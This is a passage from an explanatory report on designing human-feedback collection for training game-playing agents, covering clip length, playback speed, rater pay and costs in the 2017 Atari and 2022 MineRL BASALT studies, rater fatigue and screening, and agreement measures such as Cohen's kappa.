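In this example, any length between 1 and 4 seconds gives at least 94% of the best total, while 30-second clips give less than half. The best length depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is 0.75, because the game only makes sense over several seconds, the best length rises to 6 seconds. If *p* is 0.25, it falls to about 0.7 seconds. Christiano and colleagues did not estimate *p*, and it presumably differs between games, so their clip length is only a starting point for a new game.

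The model also assumes that raters understand clips of every length. If a clip is too short to show what happened, a quick judgement of it may be useless. Clips that were too short to understand are one possible explanation for the Qbert failure.

### What a long video costs in learning

The longest BASALT videos have 576 times as many timesteps as an Atari clip, but the rater's overall verdict is still a single answer.

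As with short clips, training spreads the rater's answer evenly over the video. If the reward model gave the chosen clip a probability *P* of being preferred, training pushes the predicted reward up in proportion to 1 − *P* at every timestep of that clip, and down by the same amount at every timestep of the other. A decisive shot that lasts 5 of an Atari clip's 25 timesteps therefore gets a fifth of the credit. If a rater rejects a full-length house-building video because the player spent five seconds damaging a neighbour's wall, those five seconds are 100 of the 14,400 timesteps, or 0.7%, and every other timestep receives as much blame as each of those 100.

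Full-episode videos still make sense for BASALT's ranking, because a ranking has to depend on the whole attempt. But Milani and colleagues also hope that others will train reward models on the published judgements, and for that purpose each answer about which player was better contains little information for the amount of video it covers. The additional questions about the location of a house or harm to the village help, because they identify what the rater liked or disliked, though not when it happened.

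Another approach is to use a reward model that can give some moments more weight than others. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 crowd workers and compared an ordinary reward model with a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate different moments in a sequence. To weight the moments differently, their transformer estimated a weighted sum of rewards. They tested both models on robot walking, maze navigation and hand manipulation, using three learning algorithms for each. With the crowd's labels, the transformer had the higher average score in eight of the nine combinations. Its largest gain was from 51.9 to 71.8, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. In the exception, it scored 69.1 against the ordinary model's 73.3.

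Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment compared reward models, not clip lengths. Still, weighting would be most useful for long clips, where spreading credit evenly is least accurate.

### Marking moments in a long video

A rater can also make many small judgements about one long video. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train DeepMind agents in a simulated 3D world called the Playhouse. In five-minute episodes, a person gave the agent instructions or asked it questions. Other people later watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint, with the dialogue, and marked moments of progress or regression. When the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, they marked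 picking up the roll as progress. They marked events such as dropping an object on the floor as regression.

The researchers had found whole episodes too different to compare, because each had its own room layout, conversation and tasks. They considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting point, but long interactions diverge even then. Marking avoids the problem because people compare an episode only with itself.

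Raters gave an average of 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds of video. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 30,000 hours of recordings. Most episodes had only one rater, so despite its size, the dataset provides little evidence of whether different raters would mark the same moments.

To learn from the marks, Abramson and colleagues trained a reward model to give each moment *t* a score *U*(*t*), based on everything that had happened in the episode so far. The probability that the later of two moments is preferable follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these scores in place of summed rewards:

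$$P(t_2 \text{ preferred to } t_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(U(t_2) - U(t_1))\right)}$$

Suppose a rater makes positive marks at 10 and 20 seconds and a negative mark at 30 seconds. These three clicks produce many training pairs:

- **5 and 15 seconds:** There is a positive mark between them, so the model learns to score the later moment higher.
- **5 and 25 seconds:** Both marks between them are positive, so the later moment should again score higher.
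- **25 and 35 seconds:** The mark between them is negative, so the earlier moment should score higher.
- **15 and 35 seconds:** The marks between them have different signs, so the system ignores the pair.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*, so it gains reward when it makes progress and loses reward when it makes a mistake. Comparing two five-minute videos would give one answer, while marking both would give about 28, each tied to a particular moment.

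The method worked well in live tests, where people gave the agent instructions and judged the results. An agent trained on both imitation and marks succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained only by imitation. But the method was mainly compared with imitation training, so the results don't show how marking would perform against pairwise comparisons of short clips.

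The team also tried a reward model that predicted a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at every timestep. It did worse in preliminary tests, possibly because a missing mark is ambiguous. A rater may leave a moment unmarked because nothing happened, the event seemed minor or they missed it.

Marking can also make an agent short-sighted, because raters may focus on progress that is easy to see and the training treats every mark as equally important. For example, an agent carrying a cup might have to put it down to open a door. If raters usually mark putting down the cup as a mistake, the agent may avoid doing so even when there is no other way through. Abramson and colleagues note that capturing judgements over longer interactions would address this but make feedback scarcer.

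These scores compare moments within a single episode, so marks do not directly rank one agent against another. For evaluation, the team used 162 scenarios taken from earlier human–agent interactions. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and raters judged each continuation a success or a failure. All agents therefore start from the same point with the same instruction, and raters judge the response to that instruction instead of a whole conversation.

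Yuan and colleagues offer a simpler form of marking in which raters pick out *keypoints*, the most important timesteps, without rating them good or bad. In their example, an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, so raters mark those two moments. A second network learns to predict such moments and guides the agent towards them. Keypoints suit tasks with a few necessary steps, but can't be used to steer an agent away from mistakes. The researchers tested keypoints only in a supplementary experiment and used ordinary comparisons for their large-scale work.

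### How long BASALT raters spent on full-episode videos

The 2022 Minecraft contest provides the best available timings for full-episode videos of game agents. The table compares the average time per judgement with the time limit for one attempt and with the average length of the human demonstrations that contestants received for training. The demonstrations, which the raters did not judge, show how long a competent attempt takes.

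| Task | Limit for one video | Average human demonstration | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 180 s | 60 s | 300 s |
| MakeWaterfall | 300 s | 84 s | 296 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 300 s | 119 s | 320 s |
| BuildVillageHouse | 720 s | 391 s | 375 s |

Each judgement included two videos, all the questions and the written justification. The justifications averaged 36–39 words, which would take about a minute to type at a typical 40 words a minute. For the house task, the form had one direct question and seven comparative ones before the overall verdict.

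The time limit for building a house is four times the limit for finding a cave, but judging house-building videos took only 25% longer on average. Each additional second in the time limit added about 0.14 seconds of judging time. If every video had run to its limit, each additional second would have added one second of judging time for raters who watched both videos at once, and two seconds for raters who watched them one after the other.

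Judgement times also vary widely around the averages. Milani and colleagues report standard errors of 271 seconds for FindCave and 315 for BuildVillageHouse, but these look like standard deviations, since 722 judgements with a standard deviation of 271 seconds would have a standard error of about 10. A standard deviation nearly as large as the average suggests that many raters finished quickly while a few took very long. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, an average of 300 seconds means that half of the judgements take less than 208. Some of the longest times may also include breaks when the page was open but nobody was watching.

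There are several ways to explain the short judging times for house building:

The videos may have ended early, because players could press Escape to end an attempt before the time limit, and competent human players usually did. If raters watched both videos in full, at the same time and at normal speed, and spent equally long on the questions in both tasks, the house videos must have averaged only 75 seconds longer than the cave videos. Among the human demonstrations, the difference was 331 seconds. Early endings can therefore be the whole explanation only if the agents' house videos were much shorter than the human ones would suggest.

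Raters may have skipped to the end of the videos. They could still compare the style and appearance of two houses quite well, because a finished house stays in place and the task required the player to show it from all sides before ending the attempt. But they couldn't tell whether the player had damaged another house ten minutes earlier. In FindCave, the last frame may show a cave without revealing that the player broke the rules by digging down to it.

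Raters may have increased the playback speed. At double speed, a 12-minute video takes six minutes, which would leave 15 seconds of the average judging time for everything else. If most house videos ran to the time limit, faster playback alone could explain the house timings only if raters watched at well over double speed.

Raters may have watched both videos at once, since the form showed them side by side. For FindCave, this would leave 120 seconds of the average judgement for the questions, even if both videos lasted the full three minutes. For MakeWaterfall, watching two full-length videos at once would take slightly longer than the entire average judgement, and for BuildVillageHouse it would take almost twice as long.

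Raters probably used some mixture of these, but the published papers do not show which. The public dataset contains the videos for each comparison, so anyone can measure their length and check how often attempts ended early. Its listed contents also include the agents' names, the answers and the justifications, but no record of pausing, skipping or playback speed.

Raters called a draw in 44% of house-building comparisons, which used longer videos, and in 28% of cave comparisons, according to the contest report by Milani and colleagues. The organisers attribute the higher share in house-building to agents that were harder to tell apart, so these figures don't show that longer videos confused the raters.

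### Evidence on playback speed from other fields

The most direct evidence on playback speed comes from research on courts, sport and education rather than games. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a murder or broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers who watched in slow motion judged the act more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. Showing both versions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

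Playback speed can also affect professional judges. In *The Impact of Video Speed on the Decision-Making Process of Sports Officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked elite football referees to assess foul play at normal speed and in slow motion. The referees gave more severe penalties when they watched in slow motion.

The effect matters for gameplay when raters have to judge intent or awareness. In slow motion, a Minecraft player who walks past a cave seems to have had plenty of time to notice it, and hesitation may look like careful thought. Slow motion is less risky for factual questions, such as whether the ball passed the paddle, and it could help with games like Qbert, where several things happen within a second. But it adds no frames, so a recording with 15 frames a second shows only 7.5 a second at half speed. Movement becomes jerkier, which might make any player look more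 like a machine.

Evidence on fast playback comes mostly from teaching. *Learning in Double Time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) found that students scored about as well on comprehension tests when they watched recorded lectures at up to twice the normal speed as when they watched at normal speed. Scores fell at 2.5 times. This result doesn't show that double speed is safe for judging gameplay. Much of a lecture's content is speech, and viewers who miss a word can often infer it from the rest of the sentence, but a rater who misses the half-second in which a player hits a villager has no similar context to infer it from.

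At four times normal speed, a Minecraft recording with one frame per game step would play at 80 frames a second. Many screens show only 60, so some frames would never appear. Fast playback also changes how efficient and human-like a player looks. The waterfall form included a question about which player moved more efficiently, and a rater who plays only one of the videos at double speed could easily get this wrong.

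Faster playback saves more time on longer videos. In the earlier example with a 1.5-second clip, doubling the speed reduces the time per answer from 3.5 to 2.75 seconds, which is too little to justify making a short clip harder to follow. If two 12-minute videos play side by side and the questions take two minutes, doubling the speed cuts the total from 14 minutes to 8. Quadrupling it cuts the total to 5 minutes, but faster playback can't shorten the two minutes spent on questions.

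### A rule for choosing the settings

The evidence supports different settings for training and for ranking. The table's recommendations on replay and layout are mainly inferences from the timings and the model above, because none of these studies tested them directly on gameplay.

| Setting | Short clips for training | Full-episode videos for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Start at 1–2 seconds and lengthen the clip if important events don't fit | Show the whole attempt |
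| Speed | Normal | Normal, or the same faster speed for both videos if a pilot supports it |
| Replay | Loop both clips until the rater answers | Allow pausing and replay, and record every jump |
| Layout | Side by side | Side by side for attempts with the same start; one after the other, in random order, if raters must follow every detail |

Short clips can loop side by side, so the rater can watch the left one on one pass and the right one on the next without having to remember either for long. When two long videos play side by side, the rater can miss a brief mistake in one while watching the other. Showing them one after the other avoids this, but it takes up to twice as long and the rater has to remember the first video while watching the second. Randomising the order at least keeps any resulting bias from always favouring the same agent.

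A small pilot can improve on the starting length. The collector shows raters clips of, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and records how long they take to answer. If one-second clips take an average of 3 seconds to judge and eight-second clips take 10, then each additional second of clip adds 1 second of rating time, and the fixed time is 2 seconds. That suggests trying lengths around 2 seconds first. The collector then spends the same amount of rating time on each candidate length, trains a reward model on each set of answers and tests all the models on the same held-out play. The test can use the game's score if there is one, or careful human judgements of longer stretches of play if not. The best length is the one whose reward model does best, even if its raters gave fewer answers.

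Before showing raters a long video, the collector can check whether they need all of it. Raters have to see the whole recording to judge harm to the village, but the final tour may be enough if they are judging only the finished house. In that case, the collector can cut both videos to the tour and tell raters about the cut, instead of leaving each rater to decide what to skip. When the ratings are for training and an attempt contains many separate successes and mistakes, the agent will probably learn more if raters mark individual moments than if they give a single verdict.

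A pilot of faster playback should have the same raters judge some pairs twice at normal speed and others once at each speed, with enough time between viewings for them to forget their first answers. People sometimes change their answers between identical viewings, so the pairs judged twice at normal speed show how much disagreement to expect. The faster speed is acceptable for a question if raters' answers agree across speeds about as often as they agree across two normal-speed viewings. The collector should run this check separately for factual questions and for questions about skill or human-likeness, because a speed that works for one kind may distort answers to the other.

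## Judgements per hour, price and fatigue

The 2017 contractors each compared short clips at a rate of about 1,000 pairs an hour, while raters in the 2022 Minecraft contest compared about 11 pairs of full-episode videos an hour. The prices differ even more, at under one cent per comparison for the short clips and almost five dollars for the Minecraft videos. Neither price carries over directly to a new project, because the two teams assumed or paid very different wages and asked for very different amounts of work.

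In the table, figures in italics are arithmetic on the published ones.

| | Atari clips, 2017 | Full-episode videos, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,000 | 3,049 |
| Rater time | about 5 hours | *273.7 hours* |
| Time per comparison | *3.6 seconds* | *323 seconds* |
| Comparisons per hour | *1,000* | *11.1* |
| Hourly pay | US minimum wage (assumed) | *$41.78* |
| Total cost | about $36 (estimate) | $14,849.16 (spent) |
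| Price per comparison | *0.7 cents* | *$4.87* |
| Price per decisive comparison | not published | *$7.76* |

### The price of a clip comparison

Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took 3–5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, or 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. They estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about 5 hours and cost about $36, which is about 1,000 an hour. At that speed and price, the 700 comparisons for a robot task would take about 42 minutes and cost about $5, and the 5,500 for an Atari game would take about 5.5 hours and cost about $40.

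The $36 is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of hours by the US minimum wage. The paper does not report what the contractors earned. At $15 an hour, the same labels would cost $75, or 1.5 cents each.

The researchers worked at a similar speed when they gave the feedback themselves. They made 900 comparisons in less than an hour to teach the backflip, and 800 in less than an hour to teach another robot to run on one leg. So 1,000 comparisons an hour looks realistic for short clips with a simple question and four answer keys.

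Christiano and colleagues compared the $36 cost of the labels with the cost of computing. Renting a machine for the day or so that an Atari run took cost about $25, so they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This argument depends on the labellers' wage. At $15 an hour, the labels would cost three times as much as the machine, and halving their number would save more than the entire cost of computing.

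The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels, which might show new behaviour, got enough weight. By the end of a 5,500-label run, 2,500 labels (45%) had dropped out of the training data. The money spent on them was not wasted, because they had guided the agent earlier.

### What the 2022 contest paid

The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, for a rate of $15 an hour. According to Milani and colleagues, workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $43.95 an hour. Elsewhere, the dataset's documentation gives the pay as roughly $15 an hour, which was the intended rate.

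The published times disagree slightly, but not by enough to matter for a budget. The totals for the four tasks add up to 273.7 hours, or 5.39 minutes for each of the 3,049 valid judgements, which lowers the hourly pay to $41.78. The 5.12-minute average may be lower because it includes the 417 answers that the organisers later threw out. If so, those answers took about 3.2 minutes on average, which would fit careless work.

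A batch of 100 judgements should take about 9 hours, give or take 0.8 hours, given a standard deviation of about 280 seconds per judgement. The total will vary more if a few unusually slow or fast raters judge the whole batch.

The organisers paid the same for every task, so longer tasks paid less per hour. All the figures in this table are calculated, and the last column is the total spending divided by the number of judgements.

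| Task | Judgements per hour | Pay per hour | Price per decisive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 12.0 | $44.93 | $6.75 |
| MakeWaterfall | 12.2 | $45.63 | $7.04 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 11.3 | $42.25 | $8.73 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 9.6 | $35.96 | $8.66 |

The page assigned each worker one of the four tasks at random, which made it harder for workers to pick only the quick ones. A collector who lets workers choose should set the fee for each task based on how long workers took on it.

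The price per decisive comparison is higher than the price per judgement because 1,135 of the 3,049 judgements were draws. It is the right price for someone who can use only clear preferences, but it overstates the cost of a ranking, since TrueSkill also uses draws to update its ratings.

Each judgement also came with answers to several other questions. Dividing the spending by all 27,905 comparison points gives 53 cents per point, compared with $4.87 per judgement, and a rate of about 102 points an hour. Asking several questions about a video that someone has already watched is efficient, but one person's nine answers about the same pair of videos are not independent evidence. If a rater misjudges which player built the better house, their answers about style and overall quality will probably be wrong too.

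Paying $3.75 for each valid judgement accounts for $11,434 of the total. The paper does not break down the other $3,415, which includes bonuses for workers who helped to debug the form. It probably also includes Amazon's commission, which would be about $2,290 at the usual 20%, and may include payment for some of the rejected answers.

If the organisers had predicted the times correctly and paid $15 an hour, the valid judgements would have cost about $4,100 in wages instead of $11,434. A pilot of 50 answers, costing $187.50 at the same fee, would have revealed the error. The higher pay may have attracted careful workers, although *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) cites research in which higher wages increased the amount of labelling work people did but not its quality.

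Payment per answer also rewards speed. At this rate, a worker who skips through the videos in two minutes earns $112.50 an hour, while one who watches for the full 15 minutes earns $15. Hourly pay removes the incentive to skip but gives raters no reason to hurry, and it requires a way to check the hours worked.

### Why one price is 670 times the other

The ratio between $4.87 and 0.7 cents splits into three factors:

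$$\frac{\$4.87}{\$0.00725} \approx \underbrace{90}_{\text{time}} \times \underbrace{5.8}_{\text{wage}} \times \underbrace{1.3}_{\text{other spending}} \approx 670$$

Only the 90-fold difference in time per comparison comes from the work itself. If both groups had earned $15 an hour and there had been no other spending, a clip comparison would have cost 1.5 cents and a full-episode comparison $1.35.

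Even that difference is not due only to video length, because the 2022 raters also read a task description, answered 5–11 extra questions and wrote a justification. Typing the 114,070 words of justifications for the valid judgements would take 48 hours at 40 words a minute, or 17% of all the rating time. A form with only left, right and draw would be cheaper, but the organisers relied on the written answers to find careless work and recommend keeping them.

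The two kinds of judgement are not interchangeable. One judgement of the house-builders cost as much as 670 clip comparisons, but those comparisons could not have ranked the house-builders, because a two-second clip can't show whether a house got built.

The format strongly affects how many comparisons people can make in a fixed time. In both years of the contest, the organisers allowed a team's training code up to ten hours of live human feedback when they retrained the leading entries. Ten hours is enough for 10,000 clip comparisons at 2017 speeds, but only 111 comparisons of whole attempts at 2022 speeds, or 28 for each of the four tasks.

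Judging a Minecraft video cost more than recording one. The organisers budgeted $10,000 to pay people $20 an hour to record human demonstrations. Across the 13,128 recorded attempts, that is 76 cents each, less than a sixth of the price of a judgement, partly because a demonstrator can find a cave in a minute and move on. A team with a small budget should therefore price demonstrations for training before it commissions comparisons of whole attempts, though demonstrations can't replace judgements for evaluation.

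### The 2021 estimate

Before the first contest, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that human evaluation would cost about $100 per submission, with each submission containing one agent for each of the four tasks. Because of this cost, they planned to pay for only one round of evaluation, at the end of the contest.

The 2022 contest spent $14,849 on 17 agents, or $873 each. Much of the difference between this and the estimate comes from the pay. If the pay had actually been $15 an hour, wages would have been about $240 per agent, still more than double the estimate. At that wage, $100 buys 6.7 hours, enough for about 74 comparisons. Since each comparison involves two agents, an agent would appear in about 37 per task, compared with 80 to 110 in 2022.

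The organisers never published what the 2021 evaluation cost, but Shah and colleagues report that the ranking took thousands of comparisons to settle. If the organisers had kept to $100 for each of the ten teams, or $1,000 in total, even 2,000 comparisons could have cost no more than 50 cents each. At $15 an hour, 50 cents pays for two minutes of work, which is too little time to watch a full cave attempt. The real cost was therefore higher, the wages were lower, or the contractors did not watch everything.

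During the 2021 contest, the organisers tried to get judgements without paying for them. The plan required teams to compare other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new one, for one or two hours in total, and the organisers added a prize lottery for people who contributed. The public ranking still received too few judgements to be reliable, and the final ranking looked completely different. Teams had spent months using the public ranking to guide their work.

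### Costs that an hourly rate hides

People have to supply training labels while the agent learns, but not at a steady rate. In the Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before training and the rest at a rate roughly proportional to 5/(*T* + 5), where *T* is the number of frames so far, in millions. If a frame counts as one timestep and the 50 million timesteps take 24 hours at an even pace, the remaining 5,000 comparisons start at about 870 an hour and fall to about 80.

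One rater is almost fully busy at the start of such a run and has less than five minutes of work per hour at the end. Keeping someone at the screen for all 24 hours would cost $174 at the minimum wage, nearly five times the $36 estimate. The 2017 team avoided this by having contractors book slots in a spreadsheet. Another solution is to train several agents at once and have one rater judge clips from all of them. Seven runs in their final hour would together require about 550 comparisons, or 33 minutes of work.

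People do not keep exactly to booked slots. Christiano and colleagues let contractors start up to 10 minutes early or late on the robot tasks and up to 30 on Atari. On one robot task, a contractor departed from the usual schedule and the agent's progress became irregular.

The server sometimes ran out of clips, and contractors were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page. A rater who makes 1,000 comparisons an hour loses about 17 comparisons for each idle minute, while one who judges full-episode videos loses a fifth of a judgement.

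Preparation also adds to the cost, because the team pays for each rater's five-minute practice game. This adds less than 2% to the paid time if a single Atari rater works for five hours, but 17% if ten people share those five hours. A larger group does spread the work and limit the effect of one bad rater.

Recording the videos is cheap compared with rating them, and the raters watched each video about nine times on average. The 2022 contest used ten Minecraft worlds for each task. An agent that used all its time on every attempt would play for 250 minutes, so 17 such players would need up to 71 hours of game time. At the 2017 price of about a dollar an hour for a rented machine, that costs around $70 if the game runs at normal speed, and several machines can share the work. Recordings of expert humans are the exception because they take a skilled player's time. Two of the organisers played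 those themselves.

Of 3,466 answers, 417 (12%) were rejected. Finding them took additional labour, since reading the accepted justifications once takes nearly 8 hours at 250 words a minute.

The rating interface may be the largest hidden expense. In 2021, the contest's new evaluation systems had technical problems, and judging finished only about a week before the workshop where the organisers presented the results. The original schedule had allowed two weeks for judging. Shah and colleagues later recommended three months between the deadline and the workshop. The 2022 judging ran from November to January, although the 65 people involved worked an average of just over four hours each, or 274 hours in total. A new team can avoid some of this work by using the rating website that Milani and colleagues have released, which includes tools for adding agents and calculating scores.

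A simple formula brings these costs together:

$$\text{price per usable answer} = \frac{w\,t\,(1+f)}{3600\,u\,v} + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *t* the seconds per answer, *f* the platform's commission, *u* the share of paid time that raters spend judging, and *v* the share of answers that pass checking. *F* is the fixed cost of building and testing the system, and *N* is the number of usable answers.

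The next table assumes $15 an hour, a 20% commission, 80% of paid time spent judging, 90% usable answers and $2,000 of set-up work. All values except the times per answer are illustrative.

| | 5,000 clip comparisons | 3,000 full-episode comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rating cost per answer | 2.5 cents | $2.24 |
| Set-up cost per answer | 40 cents | 67 cents |
| Total per answer | 42.5 cents | $2.91 |
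| Total for the project | $2,125 | $8,729 |

With clips, set-up makes up 94% of the total cost, so the wage has little effect and it is worth spending generously on clear instructions and good raters. With full-episode videos, rating makes up 77%, so shortening the form or the videos saves a significant amount. The well-known figure of less than a cent is the price of one additional label after set-up is complete.

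### Prices in later studies

Later research includes few prices to compare with these. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many recent methods have been tested only with synthetic labels, because studies with people are difficult and expensive, and that many papers do not report who gave the feedback.

They also object to the common practice of comparing methods by the number of labels each one needs. People, unlike programs, take longer to answer some questions than others. If one method needs 1,000 labels at 4 seconds each and another needs 600 at 10 seconds, the first takes about 67 minutes of human time and the second takes 100. A method that halves the number of labels may therefore save less time than expected, or none, if its questions take longer to answer.

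If raters watched the roughly 30,000 hours of recordings in the large DeepMind dataset of marked moments at normal speed without pausing, they made about 168 marks an hour. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each mark would cost about 9 cents and the whole dataset about $456,000. The price per mark is between those of the two main cases.

### What is known about fatigue

Raters may get worse as a session goes on, which would make later answers poorer value than early ones. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no attempt to measure this for human feedback in reinforcement learning. Neither the 2017 experiments nor the Minecraft contests reported how answers changed over a session.

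The raters worked long enough for fatigue to matter. Five hours of rating Atari clips meant 5,000 decisions, one every 3.6 seconds. In the 2022 contest, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each. At the average speed, that is at least 9 hours of rating per person, and roughly 27 hours for the busiest, who gave about 10% of all answers. Nobody outside the project knows whether these workers took breaks.

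The closest hint about fatigue from gameplay comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose regret-trained subjects reported trouble concentrating after only 50 pairs. The study did not track errors over time, but it suggests that the difficulty of each judgement matters as well as the number of hours.

Survey research gives stronger evidence of decline. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Jeong and colleagues that found severely altered answers in the later stages of long questionnaires. They also describe shortcuts that tired or unmotivated people take, such as choosing the first acceptable answer or giving the same one every time. In a clip study, this might appear as a long run of "left" answers, or as draws entered before anyone could have finished watching the clips.

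Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, has found something similar. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Rating full-episode videos resembles this task more than rating clips does. A rater may watch a player walk across a plain for minutes before the player spends two seconds breaking into a villager's house. Clip raters make a judgement every few seconds, which is monotonous in a different way, so Mackworth's half-hour figure may not apply to them.

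Evidence from crowd work is more reassuring. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers who had repeated the same small tasks for weeks or months, and found that the quality of their work stayed very stable. However, these workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who tired easily may have done less. Quality could also fall at the end of each sitting and still be stable from month to month.

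Raters may also improve with practice. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people start out unfamiliar with the game and then see much the same thing repeatedly. Comparing the first hour with the second might show no change because learning offset fatigue.

When raters judge clips during an agent's training, the early clips come from a clumsy agent and the late ones from a more skilled one, so raters get the more closely matched pairs when they are tired. If their answers become less consistent, the cause could be fatigue or the closer match. When the goal is to rank agents, the collector can show the pairs in random order so that no agent's videos cluster at the end of everyone's session. During training, the collector can't shuffle in clips the agent hasn't produced yet, but can bring in fresh raters for the later stages.

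### A session plan

Recommendation ITU-R BT.500, the best-known standard for judging video, sets out how to test television picture quality with human viewers. It recommends sessions of up to half an hour, starting with about five practice presentations that do not count in the results. Judging picture quality differs from judging good play, but the viewers do similar work, and the half-hour limit matches the point at which Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals.

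Half an hour is therefore a sensible starting point, though no gameplay study has tested it. The plan below uses the average speeds of the two main cases.

| | Short clips | Full-episode videos |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 5–10 pairs before the first block | 1 pair before the first block |
| Working block | 25 minutes, about 415 pairs | about 27 minutes, 5 pairs |
| Paid break | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
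| Pairs repeated as a check | 20 per block | 1 in every second block |
| Blocks needed | 14 for 5,500 new labels | about 680 for 3,049 new judgements |

A full-episode block should end after a set number of judgements rather than a set time, because a rater who is running out of time has a reason to skip the rest of a video. Two to four blocks a day per person is a cautious limit until the project has its own data. At that rate, the 14 clip blocks need four or five raters for one day. Under the full-episode plan, 65 raters would each do about ten blocks in total.

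The breaks are worth paying for if they preserve enough accuracy. Five minutes of paid break for every 25 minutes of work adds 20% to wages, which is $15 for 5,000 clip labels when labellers earn $15 an hour.

Errors raise costs because they shrink the measured difference between two agents. Suppose people who judge correctly prefer agent A in 60% of pairs, 10 points above an even split. If raters press the wrong key in a share *e* of cases, the 10 points shrink to 10 × (1 − 2*e*). With 10% errors, A appears to win 58% of the time, and with 20% errors, 56%. The number of comparisons needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so going from 10% to 20% errors multiplies that number by (8/6)², an increase of 78%. A break that adds 20% to the cost of each comparison therefore saves money if fatigue would otherwise push the error rate from 10% to more than about 13.5%.

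A project can measure its raters' fatigue with the repeated pairs. The collector takes pairs that raters judged while fresh and shows them again on another day with left and right swapped, half in the first few minutes of a session and half in the last few. If raters match their earlier answers less often at the end, the sessions are too long. Using pairs of similar difficulty at both ends keeps the agent's progress from skewing the result.

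A study needs about 200 repeated judgements at each end of a session, pooled over all raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in matching answers from 90% to 80%. For short clips, those 400 repeats take 24 minutes and cost $6 at $15 an hour. For full-episode videos, they take 36 hours and cost about $540. A small project may therefore prefer to watch for cheaper signs of fatigue, such as shorter judging times, shorter justifications or a growing share of draws late in the session.

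## Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

A cheap judgement has little value if the rater doesn't know the game or didn't watch the video. People collecting judgements can screen raters before they start, check their answers afterwards, and give some pairs of clips to two raters to see how often they agree. The organisers of the 2022 Minecraft contest screened and checked their raters thoroughly, but published no figure for agreement.

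### How the 2022 contest screened its raters

People who post jobs on Mechanical Turk accept or reject each finished piece of work. Only workers with at least 10,000 accepted jobs and a 99% acceptance rate could see the contest's task. A worker who barely met both conditions would have had about 100 rejections.

Workers then took a short Minecraft quiz, which Milani and colleagues reprint in the dataset paper. Questions covered, for example, which creatures can hurt the player, which items the player can eat and what a bed is for. Each question had several boxes to tick, and workers passed if they got 65% of the boxes right. Random ticking gets half right on average, so the quiz mainly keeps out people who have never played. It doesn't test whether someone can judge how good a house is or how sensibly a player searches for a cave.

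The last check was the written justification. Milani and colleagues rejected 417 answers for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text, or the same answer to every task, although every worker had a nearly perfect record and had passed the quiz. A good record at other jobs evidently doesn't guarantee careful work on long videos.

A written justification is now weaker evidence that a worker watched the videos, because a chatbot can write a fluent one. Asking workers to name one specific event in each video and when it happens would make their answers harder to fake and quicker to verify.

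Another check is to include pairs with an obvious answer. In the 2022 contest, a pair showing an expert player and the random agent would have worked, since anyone who prefers the random agent probably isn't watching. If raters must get at least eight out of ten such pairs right, about 5% of those who guess at random will pass, and about 1% of those who are right 95% of the time will fail. Ten pairs take 36 seconds with short clips but about 54 minutes with full-episode videos, so a full-episode project has to spread them over each rater's work.

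These check pairs should be easy. If a collector instead removes raters who often disagree with the majority on close pairs, agreement will rise partly because the collector has removed dissenting opinions. This matters most for questions of taste, such as which waterfall looks better.

Neither of the two main cases shows whether experts judge better than crowd workers. In the 2017 experiments, no robot task had labels from both an author and contractors. The Minecraft contest used eight contractors in 2021 and crowd workers in 2022, but the two groups judged different agents. Expertise probably matters little for seeing whether a character fell off a pyramid, and more for judging whether a player wasted a good position. Experts who built one of the agents may recognise it, which is a reason not to use them as raters for the final ranking.

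### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. If there are only two possible answers and each rater is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of pairs. Two raters who choose at random agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

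*Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure for two raters, compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* that they would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

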